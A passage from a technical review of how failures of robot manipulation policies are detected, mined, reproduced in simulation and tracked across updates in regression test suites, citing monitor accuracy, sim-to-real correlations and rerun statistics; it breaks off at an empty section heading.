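Some failures happen too early for a monitor to catch. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* caught 8 of 11 failures on a stove task with a physical robot, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm. In a task with two cups, it caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first, because those ended before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned. Operators stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong. This protected the robot but reduced the data for detecting later failures, because only 9% to 14% of the frames in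 a failed rollout showed the failure.

Several monitors can perform poorly at once when objects are moved. Lee and Har tested π0.5 on the tasks of one LIBERO suite with the objects in new positions. The policy succeeded in only 21% of 500 rollouts, and five monitors had an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.64. Two measured how unfamiliar the policy's features were, and two compared sampled actions. The best, Lee and Har's own, adds random noise to the policy's weights. The same monitor reached 0.96 on another suite with moved objects, so a good result on one set of tasks is weak evidence about another.

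Monitors that detect unfamiliarity can also raise false alarms. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model only on normal runs and raises an alarm when the model's predictions become uncertain. This method clearly separated normal runs from runs with an object whose colour or friction had been changed. But in Sentinel's altered box-closing scenes, three monitors that detect unfamiliar images caught every failure but also raised an alarm in every successful rollout.

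Monitors trained on one policy can also lose much of their accuracy on another. Zhang and colleagues found that Foresight reached an AUROC of 0.94 when trained on rollouts from π0.5 and tested on ACT, but only 0.56 when trained on ACT and tested on π0.5. They suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes, and that a monitor trained on ACT can mistake the recovery for a failure. For example, π0.5 may miss a toy lion, pick up the banana and then come back for the lion. π0.5 and ACT are different policies, not versions of the same one, but an update that teaches a policy to recover could cause the same problem.

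The type of policy matters as well. *SAFE* tested Sentinel's consistency check on simulated tasks and found an AUROC of 0.85 for π0-FAST but only 0.48 for π0, which is no better than chance. That test used 10 sampled actions per prediction instead of the 256 in the original work, so it may understate the check's performance.

Some of these misses may come from the threshold. *SAFECAST* (2026) extends SAFE by training and calibrating it on altered scenes, which improved detection in changed conditions. For π0-FAST, the new calibration helped more than the new training, possibly because the original threshold did not suit the changed conditions.

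Sentinel, SAFE, Foresight and the monitor of Ward and colleagues all use conformal prediction, a method that derives the alarm threshold from the scores of held-out successful or normal runs. It limits how often the monitor interrupts a successful rollout, as long as later rollouts resemble the held-out ones. Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware or drifting sensors can break this condition. Even when the condition holds, the method does not limit how many failures the monitor misses.

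### Severity and confidence

One objection is that severity matters more than confidence. A robot that hesitates and then hits someone's hand does more harm than one that confidently puts a bowl on the wrong shelf. Sentinel's design somewhat supports this objection. Agia and colleagues use its fast check for erratic failures, which can knock things over or create safety hazards, and leave consistent failures to the slow check because they consider these less urgent.

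The objection is right that a count of confident failures can mislead. In the invented example, suppose each of the old version's 20 uncaught failures breaks a glass, with a harm score of 10, while each of the new version's 40 only leaves a bowl in the wrong place, with a harm score of 2. The total harm from uncaught failures then falls from 200 to 80, so the update is an improvement even though the number of uncaught failures doubles.

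But severity describes how bad a failure is if nobody intervenes, and confidence affects whether anybody does. The expected harm from uncaught failures in a given case is

P(failure) × P(no alarm in time | failure) × harm if nobody intervenes.

A developer needs all three factors to compare two versions. The last two can depend on each other, because a mild failure may become serious while the policy keeps running.

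A regression suite should record the severity and confidence of each failure. It should also record when the alarm and the harm occurred, to show whether the alarm came early enough to prevent the harm. The four recovery levels in *LIBERO-RECOVER* could serve as a rough severity scale for manipulation, but they measure how hard it is to resume the task, not damage or injury, and they cover only recoverable failures. The scale would need additional levels for outcomes such as a broken glass or an injured hand.

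## Finding cases where the model is confident and wrong

Confident failures are hard to collect for a regression suite because they trigger no alarm. Developers can look for them in the logs of deployed robots, train a program to search for scene changes that make the policy fail, or generate large numbers of test scenes automatically. World models can also produce videos of failures, but these need a further step before they can serve as tests.

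### Random tests and low-confidence sampling

Random testing becomes less efficient as a policy improves. Suppose a policy fails in 5% of random scenes and has high confidence in a fifth of those failures. It then fails with high confidence in one rollout in 100, so finding 20 such cases takes about 2,000 rollouts. At Pantograph's pace of 160 trials in a day and a half on six robots, that would take almost 19 days. Random tests can also miss rare failure modes. If a mode occurs in one scene in 500, the chance of missing it in 500 random rollouts is (1 − 1/500)^500, or about 37%. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026) also point out in *VLAMotor* that random test generators often produce many failures with the same underlying cause.

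A common shortcut in machine learning is to check the cases in which the model is least confident. This finds failures quickly but misses the ones in which the model is confident. In the invented set of 100 rollouts used earlier to explain calibration, the 20 with the lowest confidence include 6 failures, none with confidence above the 0.9 threshold. All 8 confidently wrong failures, those above the threshold, are among the 40 rollouts with the highest confidence, which this method would check last.

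Testing only unfamiliar scenes has a similar weakness, because policies also fail in conditions like those in their training data (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024, *RoboMD*).

### Unknown unknowns

Researchers who work on classifiers call confident errors "unknown unknowns" because the model's confidence gives no hint that it is wrong. In *Beat the Machine*, first presented in 2011, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost turned the search for these errors into a paid game. Their classifiers detected web pages that advertisers want to avoid, such as pages with hate speech. Players looked for pages that the classifier would get wrong, and they earned more if it was confident in its mistake.

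Lakkaraju, Kamar, Caruana and Horvitz made the search more systematic in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2017). In one of their examples, a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats may confidently label a white dog as a cat. Errors like this tend to share features, so the method groups the model's confident predictions by their features and has a person check samples from each group. A bandit algorithm chooses which group to sample next, favouring groups that have already produced many errors but sometimes trying the others.

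Both ideas could work for robots, but checking a case takes far longer than judging a web page, which a person can do in seconds. The robot has to attempt the task, often several times.

### Mining deployment logs

Robots in use record many failures that nobody has time to watch. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes a way to sort these failures into modes without a predefined list. The input is a set of recordings, each with the moment of failure marked.

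The method first shortens each recording. Starting from the moment of failure, it moves backwards and forwards through the video and keeps a frame only if it differs enough from the last one kept. A vision-language model then describes what happened and suggests a cause. A language model groups these explanations several times, using differently worded prompts, and merges the results into one taxonomy of failure modes. It then assigns recordings to one or more modes and marks any that fit none. The output lists each mode's name, description, keywords and frequency.

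Gupta and colleagues tested the method on RoboFail, a set of kitchen failures that experts had already sorted into eight modes. The merged taxonomy covered all eight, but the method's explanations were less reliable. Another language model rated 76% of them as agreeing with the experts' explanations for simulated failures, but only 57% for failures on a physical robot. A plausible but wrong explanation can put a failure in the wrong group and lead developers to collect the wrong training data.

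The taxonomy helped retrain a robot that navigates offices using a camera. The robot's failures included collisions with thin objects and featureless walls, so Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 extra training samples in places with these hazards. The failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when the same number of samples was collected uniformly. The rollouts took place in a simulated building, and the robot had no arm, so the benefit for manipulation may differ. The overall failure rates also don't show whether the retrained policy fails in any cases where it previously succeeded.

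The method's main weakness here is that it will miss most confident failures if a robot saves a recording only when its monitor raises an alarm or an operator steps in. To find more of them, developers can check a random sample of the attempts without an alarm. In the earlier invented example, 20 of the old version's 920 attempts without an alarm failed, so checking 200 of them would find about four failures. The method also doesn't record the model's confidence, and it can only find failures in conditions that the robots have already encountered.

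### RoboMD's search over scene changes

RoboMD trains a second model to look for conditions in which a policy fails. It treats the policy as a black box, so it works for any policy that testers can run. Testers first run the policy under a limited set of changes, such as different objects, table colours and lighting, and label each rollout a success or a failure.

RoboMD then builds a map of these conditions. One network processes the camera image and another processes a short description of the change, and together they turn each rollout into a point described by 512 numbers. Training moves rollouts with the same outcome closer together and those with different outcomes further apart. For two rollouts a distance d apart, the training error is

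- d, if their outcomes match
- max(0, m − d), if their outcomes differ

where m is a minimum separation chosen by the developers. If m is 1, a success and a failure 0.3 apart add an error of 0.7, and they add nothing once they are at least 1 apart. Training also includes the ordinary error for predicting success or failure.

A reinforcement-learning agent searches this map. At each step it proposes a point, and the program finds the nearest labelled rollout and uses its outcome. In slides for a 2026 conference, Sagar and colleagues illustrate this with groceries. If the nearest labelled rollout is one with a Fanta bottle, the agent's reward depends on whether the robot failed with the Fanta bottle. The reward is

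- K₁ / (1 + p) − 5n for a failure
- −K₂ / (H × (1 + p)) for a success

where K₁ and K₂ are constants, H is the search horizon, p grows with the distance from known rollouts, and n counts how often the agent has repeated the same choice in a row. With an invented K₁ of 100 and a p of 1, a new failure earns 50, while one with three repeats earns 35. The distance term keeps the agent near conditions with known outcomes, and the repeat term stops it from returning to one failure again and again.

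No robot moves during this search, so each step takes very few resources, but RoboMD can only predict failures, not observe them. After training, the agent ranks conditions, including untested ones, by how likely they are to cause a failure. Some points on the map may not match any physically possible scene.

In one test, RoboMD had to identify which of two rollouts had failed. It was right in 81% of pairs on average across three tasks, compared with 54% for the best general vision-language model tested, GPT-4o with five examples. On 21 unseen changes, RoboMD's accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks. On a physical robot, it correctly ranked four objects by how likely they were to cause a failure, but only one of them, a piece of bread, was new to it. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well RoboMD predicts failures in unfamiliar conditions.

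Sagar and colleagues also used the ranking to retrain a cube-lifting policy. Training on the top-ranked failures raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%, while training on all known failures raised it to 85.5%. The top-ranked failures took up 1.3 GB of data, compared with 9.0 GB for all known failures. Training RoboMD itself took about 12 hours per task on one H100 graphics processor.

RoboMD's main blind spot is kinds of change that nobody thought of. People choose the changes in the first set of rollouts from experience, and the reward keeps the search close to them, so other kinds are unlikely to appear. The search also doesn't use the policy's confidence. Sagar and colleagues suggest using RoboMD for automated regression testing, but its outcome labels come from one version of the policy. After an update, developers would have to rerun at least some of the labelled conditions, or the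 search would still target the old version's failures.

### Automatic test generation

*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) generates complete scenes at random in a simulator. Given a task and a library of objects, it chooses and positions the objects the robot must handle, then adds distracting objects if the tester wants them. It can also change the brightness and slightly move or turn the camera. It rejects impossible tasks, such as balancing an apple on a ball, and checks success automatically, for example by measuring how high the robot lifted an object.

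The study generated 18,604 scenes and ran seven VLAs in them, which took about 586 GPU hours. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and were weak by current standards. Their average success rate was 12.4% for picking up an object and 0.5% for putting one object inside another. Random scenes produce many failures in models this weak, but far fewer in a policy that usually succeeds.

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that is more useful for regression testing. They started with 1,434 rollouts in which a model had succeeded. When they changed only the brightness, 61.3% still succeeded. When they changed only the camera position and angle, 34.0% did. Some of the rollouts would probably have failed even if rerun unchanged, but the experiment shows how testers can make difficult cases by altering easy ones, where a policy is more likely to be confident.

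Generating test cases automatically is harder when a tester has no program to judge success. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by comparing the arm's paths in two related rollouts. Replacing "pick" with "grab", adding an object well out of the way or slightly changing the light should leave the path almost the same. Adding "don't" to the instruction should change the path. Moving the target by a distance s should change the path by between αs and βs, where the tester chooses α and β. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, moving an apple by 10 cm should change the path by 5 to 20 cm.

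Valle and colleagues evaluated these five rules on 9,320 pairs of rollouts, using five VLAs and two simulated robots. The same rules work for many tasks, and they can reveal clumsy or unstable movements even when the robot completes the task. But a broken rule does not prove a failure, because a robot can take two very different paths to the same goal. A policy can also fail without breaking a rule. If it misses an apple the same way at both brightness levels, its path hardly changes and the test passes. The rules about negation and moved targets are more promising for finding confident errors, because they can expose a policy that repeats a memorised movement regardless of the instruction or scene.

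VLAMotor starts with scenes from VLATest and chooses the ones most likely to cause failures. For each scene, it uses the policy's internal features to find the most similar moments in the training data, then compares the policy's action with the demonstrators' actions at those moments. More similar moments get more weight. If three moments have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy's action matches the demonstrator's in the first two, the action gets a support score of 0.8. VLAMotor selects scenes with low support scores and removes those that are too similar to one another.

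VLAMotor's scene selection was good at finding failures in general. The policies failed in 1,108 of the 1,200 selected scenes, and VLAMotor reports 18.93% better failure coverage than VLATest. It then uses an AI agent to turn failed attempts into successful ones, which become new training data. But judging by its ranking rule, VLAMotor would tend to pass over confident failures. Suppose a policy reaches for a familiar bowl much as the demonstrators did but closes the gripper slightly too high. The training data strongly support that action, so the scene ranks low. This tendency is inferred from the method, not measured, and some of the selected failures may still be confident by another signal. A tester could also run some of the best-supported scenes, which would produce fewer failures per rollout, but a larger share of them might be confident.

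*FATE-VLA* (2026) is another proposal for failure-aware test generation for VLAs.

### Failures imagined by a world model

*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes Dream2Fix, which makes videos of failures from recordings of successes. It changes the recorded actions around when the gripper opens or closes, and a world model generates a video of what might happen next. The gripper may close too late, too weakly or not at all, or the arm may be slightly out of place. Li and colleagues chose these four types of failure because current world models can reproduce them reliably, so the videos don't include other types.

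Automatic checks then remove faulty videos. A vision-language model checks that each video shows a failure and has no serious visual errors. Other checks compare the visible movement with the recorded actions, detect impossible joint movements, and track points across the image to see whether objects jump or deform. Together, all these checks rejected 41.9% of the videos and left more than 120,000. CureWM, a world-model repair method discussed later, also uses altered demonstrations.

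A model trained on these videos to suggest corrections scored 81.3% on similar generated videos but 47.2% on recordings of real failures. A physical robot carrying out the model's corrections recovered in 46% of 50 attempts. The synthetic data were useful, since the best general model in the same test scored 37.4% on the real recordings. But a model's score on generated failures can be a poor guide to its performance on real ones.

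In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) take the robot's motion from a recorded failure and insert it into a recording of a success with different objects or a different layout. A world model then generates the resulting video. They combined each of 27 failures with two successful recordings and generated every combination twice, which gave 108 videos. From these they selected 75 failure clips. The intended failure occurred in 69 and a different one in the other 6, so copying the motion of a failure doesn't guarantee the same outcome, even inside the world model.

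The clips helped train a failure detector for a two-armed industrial robot. With the extra clips, it detected 33 of 36 real failures, compared with 28 for the better of two detectors trained only on real recordings. It raised no alarms in 41 successful attempts, while the other detector raised alarms in five of them. Santhosh and colleagues call this comparison preliminary. The detectors also had different amounts of training, and people corrected some test labels after reviewing false alarms.

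An imagined failure doesn't show that the policy would fail. In both methods, the developers supplied the faulty motion, and the policy might never make that motion in that scene. The world model may also predict a drop where a real gripper would have held on. And because the policy did not act, there is no confidence reading for the failure.

To turn such a video into a test case, a developer must recreate the scene in a simulator or on a robot and let the current policy act. For Dream2Fix, the opening scene comes from a successful demonstration, so the policy may succeed from there. The developer can instead start just after the imagined mistake, for example with the bowl already on its side, to test whether the policy recovers. The case counts as a failure only if the policy fails when it runs, and the same applies to the conditions that RoboMD predicts will cause a failure.

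### Ranking failures by confidence

Developers can add a confidence measure to any of these methods. They first fix the confidence signal, when to read it, and the threshold. They then run the policy on each candidate case and record its confidence before the outcome is known. Afterward, they keep the failures whose confidence was above the threshold and sort them from highest to lowest confidence.

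A confidence signal that is available before the robot's first action can save many rollouts. The policy needs only the opening images and the instruction to produce it, so a simulator can collect readings for 1,000 scenes without running any of the tasks. If 300 scenes are above the threshold, the tester only has to run those, because by this measure the policy is not confident in the other 700. Signals that depend on later events, such as a missed grasp, still require the robot to start the task.

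Some cases at the top of the list will be bad luck, since even a well-calibrated model sometimes fails when its confidence is high. To enter the suite, a case must fail at least three of five new rollouts, which removes most of these. A case with a true 95% chance of success would fail that often only about 0.1% of the time.

Confidence can also guide the search for failures. In RoboMD, a developer could multiply the reward for each failure by the confidence recorded in that rollout, as *Beat the Machine* paid more for confident errors. Testers with a taxonomy of failure modes from deployment logs could follow Lakkaraju and colleagues and run more rollouts on the modes that have produced the most confident failures, while still sampling the rest.

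None of the robot studies described above is known to have ranked the failures seen in execution by how confident the policy had been beforehand. Gupta and colleagues recorded no confidence, RoboMD's search does not use it, and VLAMotor favours uncertain cases. The procedure is therefore inferred from work on classifiers and from the definition of a confidently wrong case, and its likely benefit for robots is untested.

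### Cost, realism and blind spots

| Method | Main cost | Realism | Failures it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log mining | Collecting logs and checking outcomes | High, if the recordings come from real use | Unnoticed failures and conditions not yet met |
| RoboMD | Labelled rollouts and about 12 hours of computing per task | Depends on the rollouts, and predictions need testing | Changes unlike those in the first rollouts |
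| VLATest | About 20 seconds of simulation per rollout | Limited by the simulator | Rare failures and changes outside its generator |
| Metamorphic testing | Two rollouts per comparison | Depends on where the rollouts take place | Mistakes that do not break the chosen rules |
| VLAMotor | Simulation and access to training data and internal features | Limited by the simulator | Failures in familiar scenes |
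| Dream2Fix and FailureGen | Generating and filtering videos, then running the policy | Realistic images, but uncertain physics | Failures the world model cannot reproduce |

The methods can fill some of one another's gaps. For example, failure modes from deployment logs can suggest starting conditions for RoboMD, and VLATest can vary a scene in which a real robot failed. But even a large collection of failures cannot show how common they are. The 92% failure rate in VLAMotor's tests applies to scenes chosen because the policy was likely to fail in them. To estimate how often a robot is confidently wrong in normal use, developers need a random sample of its attempts there, including those that raised no alarm.

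## Turning failures into a suite and keeping it valid

To turn a failure into a test, developers must be able to recreate the situation for a later version of the policy, perhaps months afterwards, and judge the result by the same rule. They also need to know how often the old version fails there, because a single failure may have been bad luck.

### What a stored case contains

Suppose a robot reaches for a blue cup, closes its gripper 1 cm to the left of the handle and carries nothing to the shelf. The record of this invented case could look like this:

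| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Put the blue cup on the shelf" |
| Starting state | Cup 42 cm in front of the arm's base and 11 cm to the left, handle towards the robot; joint angles; opening image from each camera; 310 lux at the front camera |
| Hardware | Serial numbers of arm and gripper, date of the last change of gripper pads, camera calibration |
| Software | Policy version 14, code version, random seed, number of actions executed per chunk |
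| Confidence trace | 0.93 before the first action, 0.91 just before the gripper closes, 0.94 on the way to the shelf; threshold 0.90; no alarm |
| Outcome | Failure, because the cup was not standing on the shelf after 30 seconds |
| Failure mode | Missed grasp, then empty transport; first visible error at 6.2 seconds |
| Severity | 1 out of 10; the cup is still upright on the table |
| Reset tolerance | Cup within 5 mm and 5 degrees, light within 50 lux |
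| Reruns | Version 14 failed 9 of 10 |

The reset tolerance depends on the failure. If an operator puts this cup back 1 cm too far to the left, the same faulty movement catches the handle and the failure seems to be gone. Developers can find the tolerance by moving the cup in small steps and noting where the old version's failure rate changes.

The hardware entries matter because motor offsets differ even between arms of the same design, as Hickok (2026) notes in *SO-101 Bench*. Cowling measured the light at six points for every block of tests and recorded the exact software version. The light measurements showed that the main tests had run at about half the brightness of the demonstrations. By contrast, *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), an evaluation of policies on a set of low-cost arms, did not measure the objects' starting positions, so readers cannot tell from its results which positions a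 policy succeeds in.

The confidence trace applies only to version 14. Each later version gets its own trace, outcome and failure mode, but the instruction, starting state and success rule stay the same.

### Restoring the scene on a robot

In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe an online service that tests policies on ten physical robots. In their experience, one model's success rate on one task could swing from 0% to 100% between sessions with the same objects, depending partly on who set up the scene. When a model's developers placed the objects, they learned from earlier attempts which positions worked and drifted towards them. Testers new to the task hit those positions only by chance.

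To fix this, they lay a saved opening image over the live camera picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. The tester needs no special knowledge of the task. Yakefu and colleagues found that this gave more stable results than using testers who had collected the demonstrations. For a regression case, the saved image comes from the start of the failed rollout, so robots in use must store the beginning of each attempt as well as the seconds around the failure. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) uses the same overlay with images from a simulator, so testers can run the same starting state in simulation and on the real robot.

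An overlay cannot restore every test condition. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*, a carton and a strip of velcro wore down during the evaluation, and one robot's front camera was misaligned for every policy except one. If two of those policies had been the old and new versions of one model, the misalignment could have produced a false regression. *CLIFT* (2026), which retrains a humanoid robot's policy in repeated cycles, uses identical layouts for every model and cycle but acknowledges that hardware wear, lighting and small shifts in object position can still make a task much easier or harder.

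Yakefu and colleagues accept the remaining changes in light and camera position as disturbances that a good policy should tolerate. This is reasonable for ranking policies by general ability but less suitable for checking whether a 1 cm miss still occurs. For that, developers need to check the light, the cameras and the wear of the objects against the record before each session.

### Rebuilding the scene in simulation

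*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns a physical robot's failures into simulated scenes and then retrains the policy in them. The first step is diagnosis, in which a program compares frames from two cameras and picks up to ten moments when the picture changes most. It keeps about ten seconds around each moment, adds the start and end of the rollout, and arranges up to 24 time points from each interval on one sheet, with both camera views side by side.

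A vision-language model, GPT-5.5, checks the sheets in order for the earliest visible error, then returns to that sheet to find the exact frame. The record lists the object, the operation that failed, the type of failure and the conditions that may have contributed, such as friction, lighting or the object's position. For the cup, it should identify the missed grasp as the failure, not the empty shelf at the end.

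The diagnosis matched a human annotator's on both stage and cause in 69 of 80 failed rollouts, and a second attempt corrected five more. Of the remaining six, four involved slight camera shifts and two involved lighting changes. On a public set of failures, the best of several models, without adaptation to that set, identified the cause only 65% of the time. In two errors that Yu and colleagues examined, the model had mistaken an obvious later consequence for the original fault. The record also includes the model's confidence in its diagnosis, which is not a calibrated probability and is unrelated to the policy's confidence.

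The next stage rebuilds the scene. A person films the workspace with a phone, and software converts the video into a 3D Gaussian splat, a cloud of small coloured blobs that can produce realistic images from new angles. The robot photographs each object from several sides with its wrist camera, which also measures depth. The software uses these pictures to build a solid shape for the physics simulation and a matching splat for the images. Rebuilding the workspace takes 25 to 30 minutes and is done once, and each new object adds 5 to 10 minutes.

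F4R then varies the conditions named in the diagnosis around their original values and holds the others fixed or nearly fixed. In the cup case, it would move the cup and turn its handle but leave the background unchanged. It discards scenes in which objects overlap or lie out of reach.

Finally, F4R runs the old policy in the rebuilt scenes. If the policy succeeds more than 70% of the time, the scenes have not reproduced the weakness, so F4R rejects them and repeats the diagnosis and reconstruction. After three rejections in a row, it stops targeting the specific failure and varies the scene broadly.

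This check catches many wrong diagnoses, but the old policy may also fail in simulation because the simulator is faulty. In another of Yu and colleagues' tests, a policy hung a cup on a rack in 80% of real attempts and 20% of simulated ones. A rebuilt version of that task would pass the check even if it didn't reproduce the original failure. Developers can reduce this risk by comparing how the policy fails in the real and simulated scenes, for example whether it misses on the same side of the handle. They can also rebuild a scene in which the robot succeeded and confirm that the old policy succeeds there too.

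A simulated case can start partway through an attempt. F4R marks a restart window that opens one to six seconds before the error. Starting there tests the grasp quickly, but a new version of the policy might never bring the arm to that position, so the suite also needs the full attempt. Transparent, reflective and thin objects are hard to rebuild in simulation, and Yu and colleagues have not validated the method on soft objects.

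### How well simulated results predict real ones

Yu and colleagues trained three policies on each of eight tasks, using more demonstrations each time, and tested all 24 both on the robot and in simulation. The correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.76. For regression testing, it matters more whether the two rates move in the same direction when the policy changes. Each step to a larger training set resembles an update, which gives 16 comparisons. Both rates rose in 14 of them. In one, the real rate was already 100%, and in the last the two moved in opposite directions. These are three of the 16:

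| Task | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a drawer | 70% → 100% | 65% → 95% |
| Hang a cup on a rack | 60% → 80% | 10% → 20% |
| Stack bowls | 50% → 80% | 78% → 51% |

A developer who relied on the simulator would have rejected the policy that stacked bowls better on the robot. Chance may have exaggerated the real improvement, because each real rate comes from only 20 rollouts. The simulated rates are less subject to chance because each comes from 100.

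A simulator can also agree with the robot on averages but disagree on single cases. Hickok ran five policies in a simulated copy of a robot's workspace and on the robot itself. The simulator ranked the policies in the right order, although it overestimated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. But matched episodes had the same outcome only 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the policy. Of the 67 disagreements, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the robot. A formerly failing case that passes in simulation therefore still needs a run on the robot.

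Tasks that require precision are harder to simulate. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.96 for general handling tasks but 0.74 once three precision tasks were included. A policy can also reach the same outcome in different ways in simulation and on the robot. One policy put a spoon in a bowl on the first try on the robot but could need several attempts in simulation.

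*MANIGUARD* (2026) tested each of three policies under four matched conditions, with 30 rollouts per condition in simulation and 30 on the robot. Task success in simulation and on the robot had a correlation of 0.91. For safety, the simulator predicted which policy was safer but not how unsafe each policy was, so a severity score from simulation is a poor guide to the absolute level of harm. The failure modes carried over better. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the robot.

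These correlations apply to the robots, tasks and policies that each team tested. Hickok cites a later study in which rankings from SIMPLER, a widely used simulator, agreed only weakly with the results of 1,115 new real rollouts. Before relying on a simulated suite, developers need to run a sample of its cases on their own robot, with at least two versions of the policy.

### Why one failure is not enough

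Suppose a policy fails 30% of the time from a certain starting state, and a developer stores that state as a test case after one failure. The unchanged policy will pass 70% of reruns. If the developer has 20 such cases and runs each once after an update that did nothing, about 14 will pass and be reported as repairs.

Let q be the chance of failure from a given starting state. A state enters the suite with probability q and fails again with probability q, so the share of stored cases that fail on the next run is E[q²] / E[q], where E is the average over all the states tested. If 80 of 100 states have a q of 0.1 and the other 20 have a q of 0.9, one run of each yields 8 + 18 = 26 failures on average. When the same policy reruns those 26, about 17 fail again and 9 appear fixed.

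Cowling's retests of unchanged models show the size of this effect on a real arm. Of 44 placements that failed the first time, 23 succeeded the second time, and of 56 that succeeded the first time, 39 succeeded again. The second run succeeded in 62% of all placements and in 52% of those that had failed before, so one failure was a weak predictor of another.

The rule of at least three failures in five new rollouts admits 16% of states with a q of 0.3 and 99% of those with a q of 0.9. But every admitted case failed at least 60% of its admission runs, even if the policy usually succeeds from that state. If developers compare the new version with these runs, some cases will still look repaired when the policy has not improved on them.

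They therefore need to discard the admission runs and run the old version again, alongside the new one. If the update changed nothing, both versions fail with probability q, so the expected difference in their failure rates is zero however the case was chosen. Running both in the same session also protects against changes in light, wear and camera position. In one protocol from Yakefu and colleagues, the tester sets up the scene, the computer then picks a model at random, and the tester doesn't know which one is running.

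The same problem affects cases that developers store because the policy passed them. If a state where the policy succeeds 70% of the time enters the suite after one pass, about 30% of its reruns will fail even with an unchanged policy, and each failure will look like a negative flip. Developers need to rerun the old version on these cases too.

Extra runs are most useful where the outcome is least predictable. If a task succeeds with probability q, the variance of a single result is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and about 0.05 when q is 0.95. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 agents that control robots, ran the 23 most variable of its 42 tasks on four layouts each and the other 19 on one. These 111 episodes gave a total that varied less than the total from 126 episodes spread evenly over the tasks. Every agent faced the same layouts, and tasks with more runs did not count for more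 in the score.

*RoboDojo* (2026) repeated an evaluation of three policies on 18 real tasks three times. The overall results barely changed, but results on several tasks varied much more, especially those involving contact or several stages. Developers who want to claim that a particular failure is gone therefore need to run that case more times than an overall score would require.

### Who judges success

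A suite with hundreds of cases, each run several times, produces more video than most teams can watch. Many researchers use a vision-language model to judge the runs instead. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how reliable this is, using 13 models and 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The models were given the instruction and the recording, and had to say whether the robot had succeeded.

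The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77. The models did well when they could judge success by which object had moved and poorly when success depended on contact. None exceeded 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks, where guessing would give 0.50. All five models trained to detect robot failures scored below the general models they were built from, though two of the differences were tiny. The panel didn't include the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

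The errors matter for confident failures because the model whose reasoning the team examined tended to report success when the evidence was unclear. In one recording, the grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws in one camera view, but two other views showed them still on the table, and the model reported success. An automatic judge could make the same mistake with the missed cup.

Suppose the true failure rate is f, and the judge recognises a share s of failures and a share c of successes. The failure rate it reports is

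s × f + (1 − c) × (1 − f).

If two versions have true failure rates that differ by d, their reported rates differ by (s + c − 1) × d. The factor s + c − 1 equals 2b − 1, where b is balanced accuracy, the average of s and c. A true fall in failures from 20% to 10% therefore appears as a fall of 5.4 percentage points at a balanced accuracy of 0.77, and 2 points at 0.60.

This calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate for both versions. If an update replaces dropped cups with narrowly missed grasps, the judge may overlook more of the new failures and report an improvement that did not occur.

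A majority vote of the best three models scored 0.78, only slightly better than the 0.76 of the best one alone. Cropping the video to the area that decides the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.3 points, correcting 223 judgments but making 160 correct ones wrong.

Where possible, a case should have a rule that doesn't require such judgment. In simulation, Hickok checks object positions directly and requires the success condition to hold for five seconds. In tests with a real robot, a sensor in the shelf could register the cup's weight. For the remaining cases, people can watch the recordings without knowing which version they show. Yu and colleagues scored their real trials this way and counted unclear outcomes as failures.

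### How stable failure categories are

Developers can follow a failure mode across updates only if its definition still fits the new version. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, compared two VLAs with different architectures, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks that neither had trained on. The tasks had 74 distinct instructions, of which OpenVLA-OFT failed at least once on 73 and π0.5 on 60. One person assigned each of these 133 pairs of instruction and model to one of four modes:

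| Failure mode | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the wrong one of several identical bowls when asked for "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Takes a can when asked for the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right object but moves too far or too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first part and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

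The two models have very similar shares of failures in each category, which suggests that a set of categories can still apply after a change of architecture. But both models had trained on the same 40 tasks, which may explain part of the similarity, and similar shares don't show that the models failed in the same way on the same instruction. Only one annotator labeled the failures, so we don't know how often a second would have chosen differently. All the labels come from simulation.

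Other policies need different categories. In most of the Diffusion Policy failures in Cowling's first tests, the arm never moved, which doesn't fit any of these four categories well. A suite therefore needs an "other" category, which developers should check for new failure modes after each update.

Annotators also need written rules for telling failure modes apart. Kwon and colleagues count acting on the wrong object as a misunderstanding if the instruction describes the object by position, and as a perception failure if the instruction names it. If annotators applied that rule to one version but not the next, failures would seem to move between the two modes. Labeling each rollout is also safer than labeling each instruction, because on one task, closing the top drawer, the policy failed differently each time.

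### Duplicates, weights and retirement

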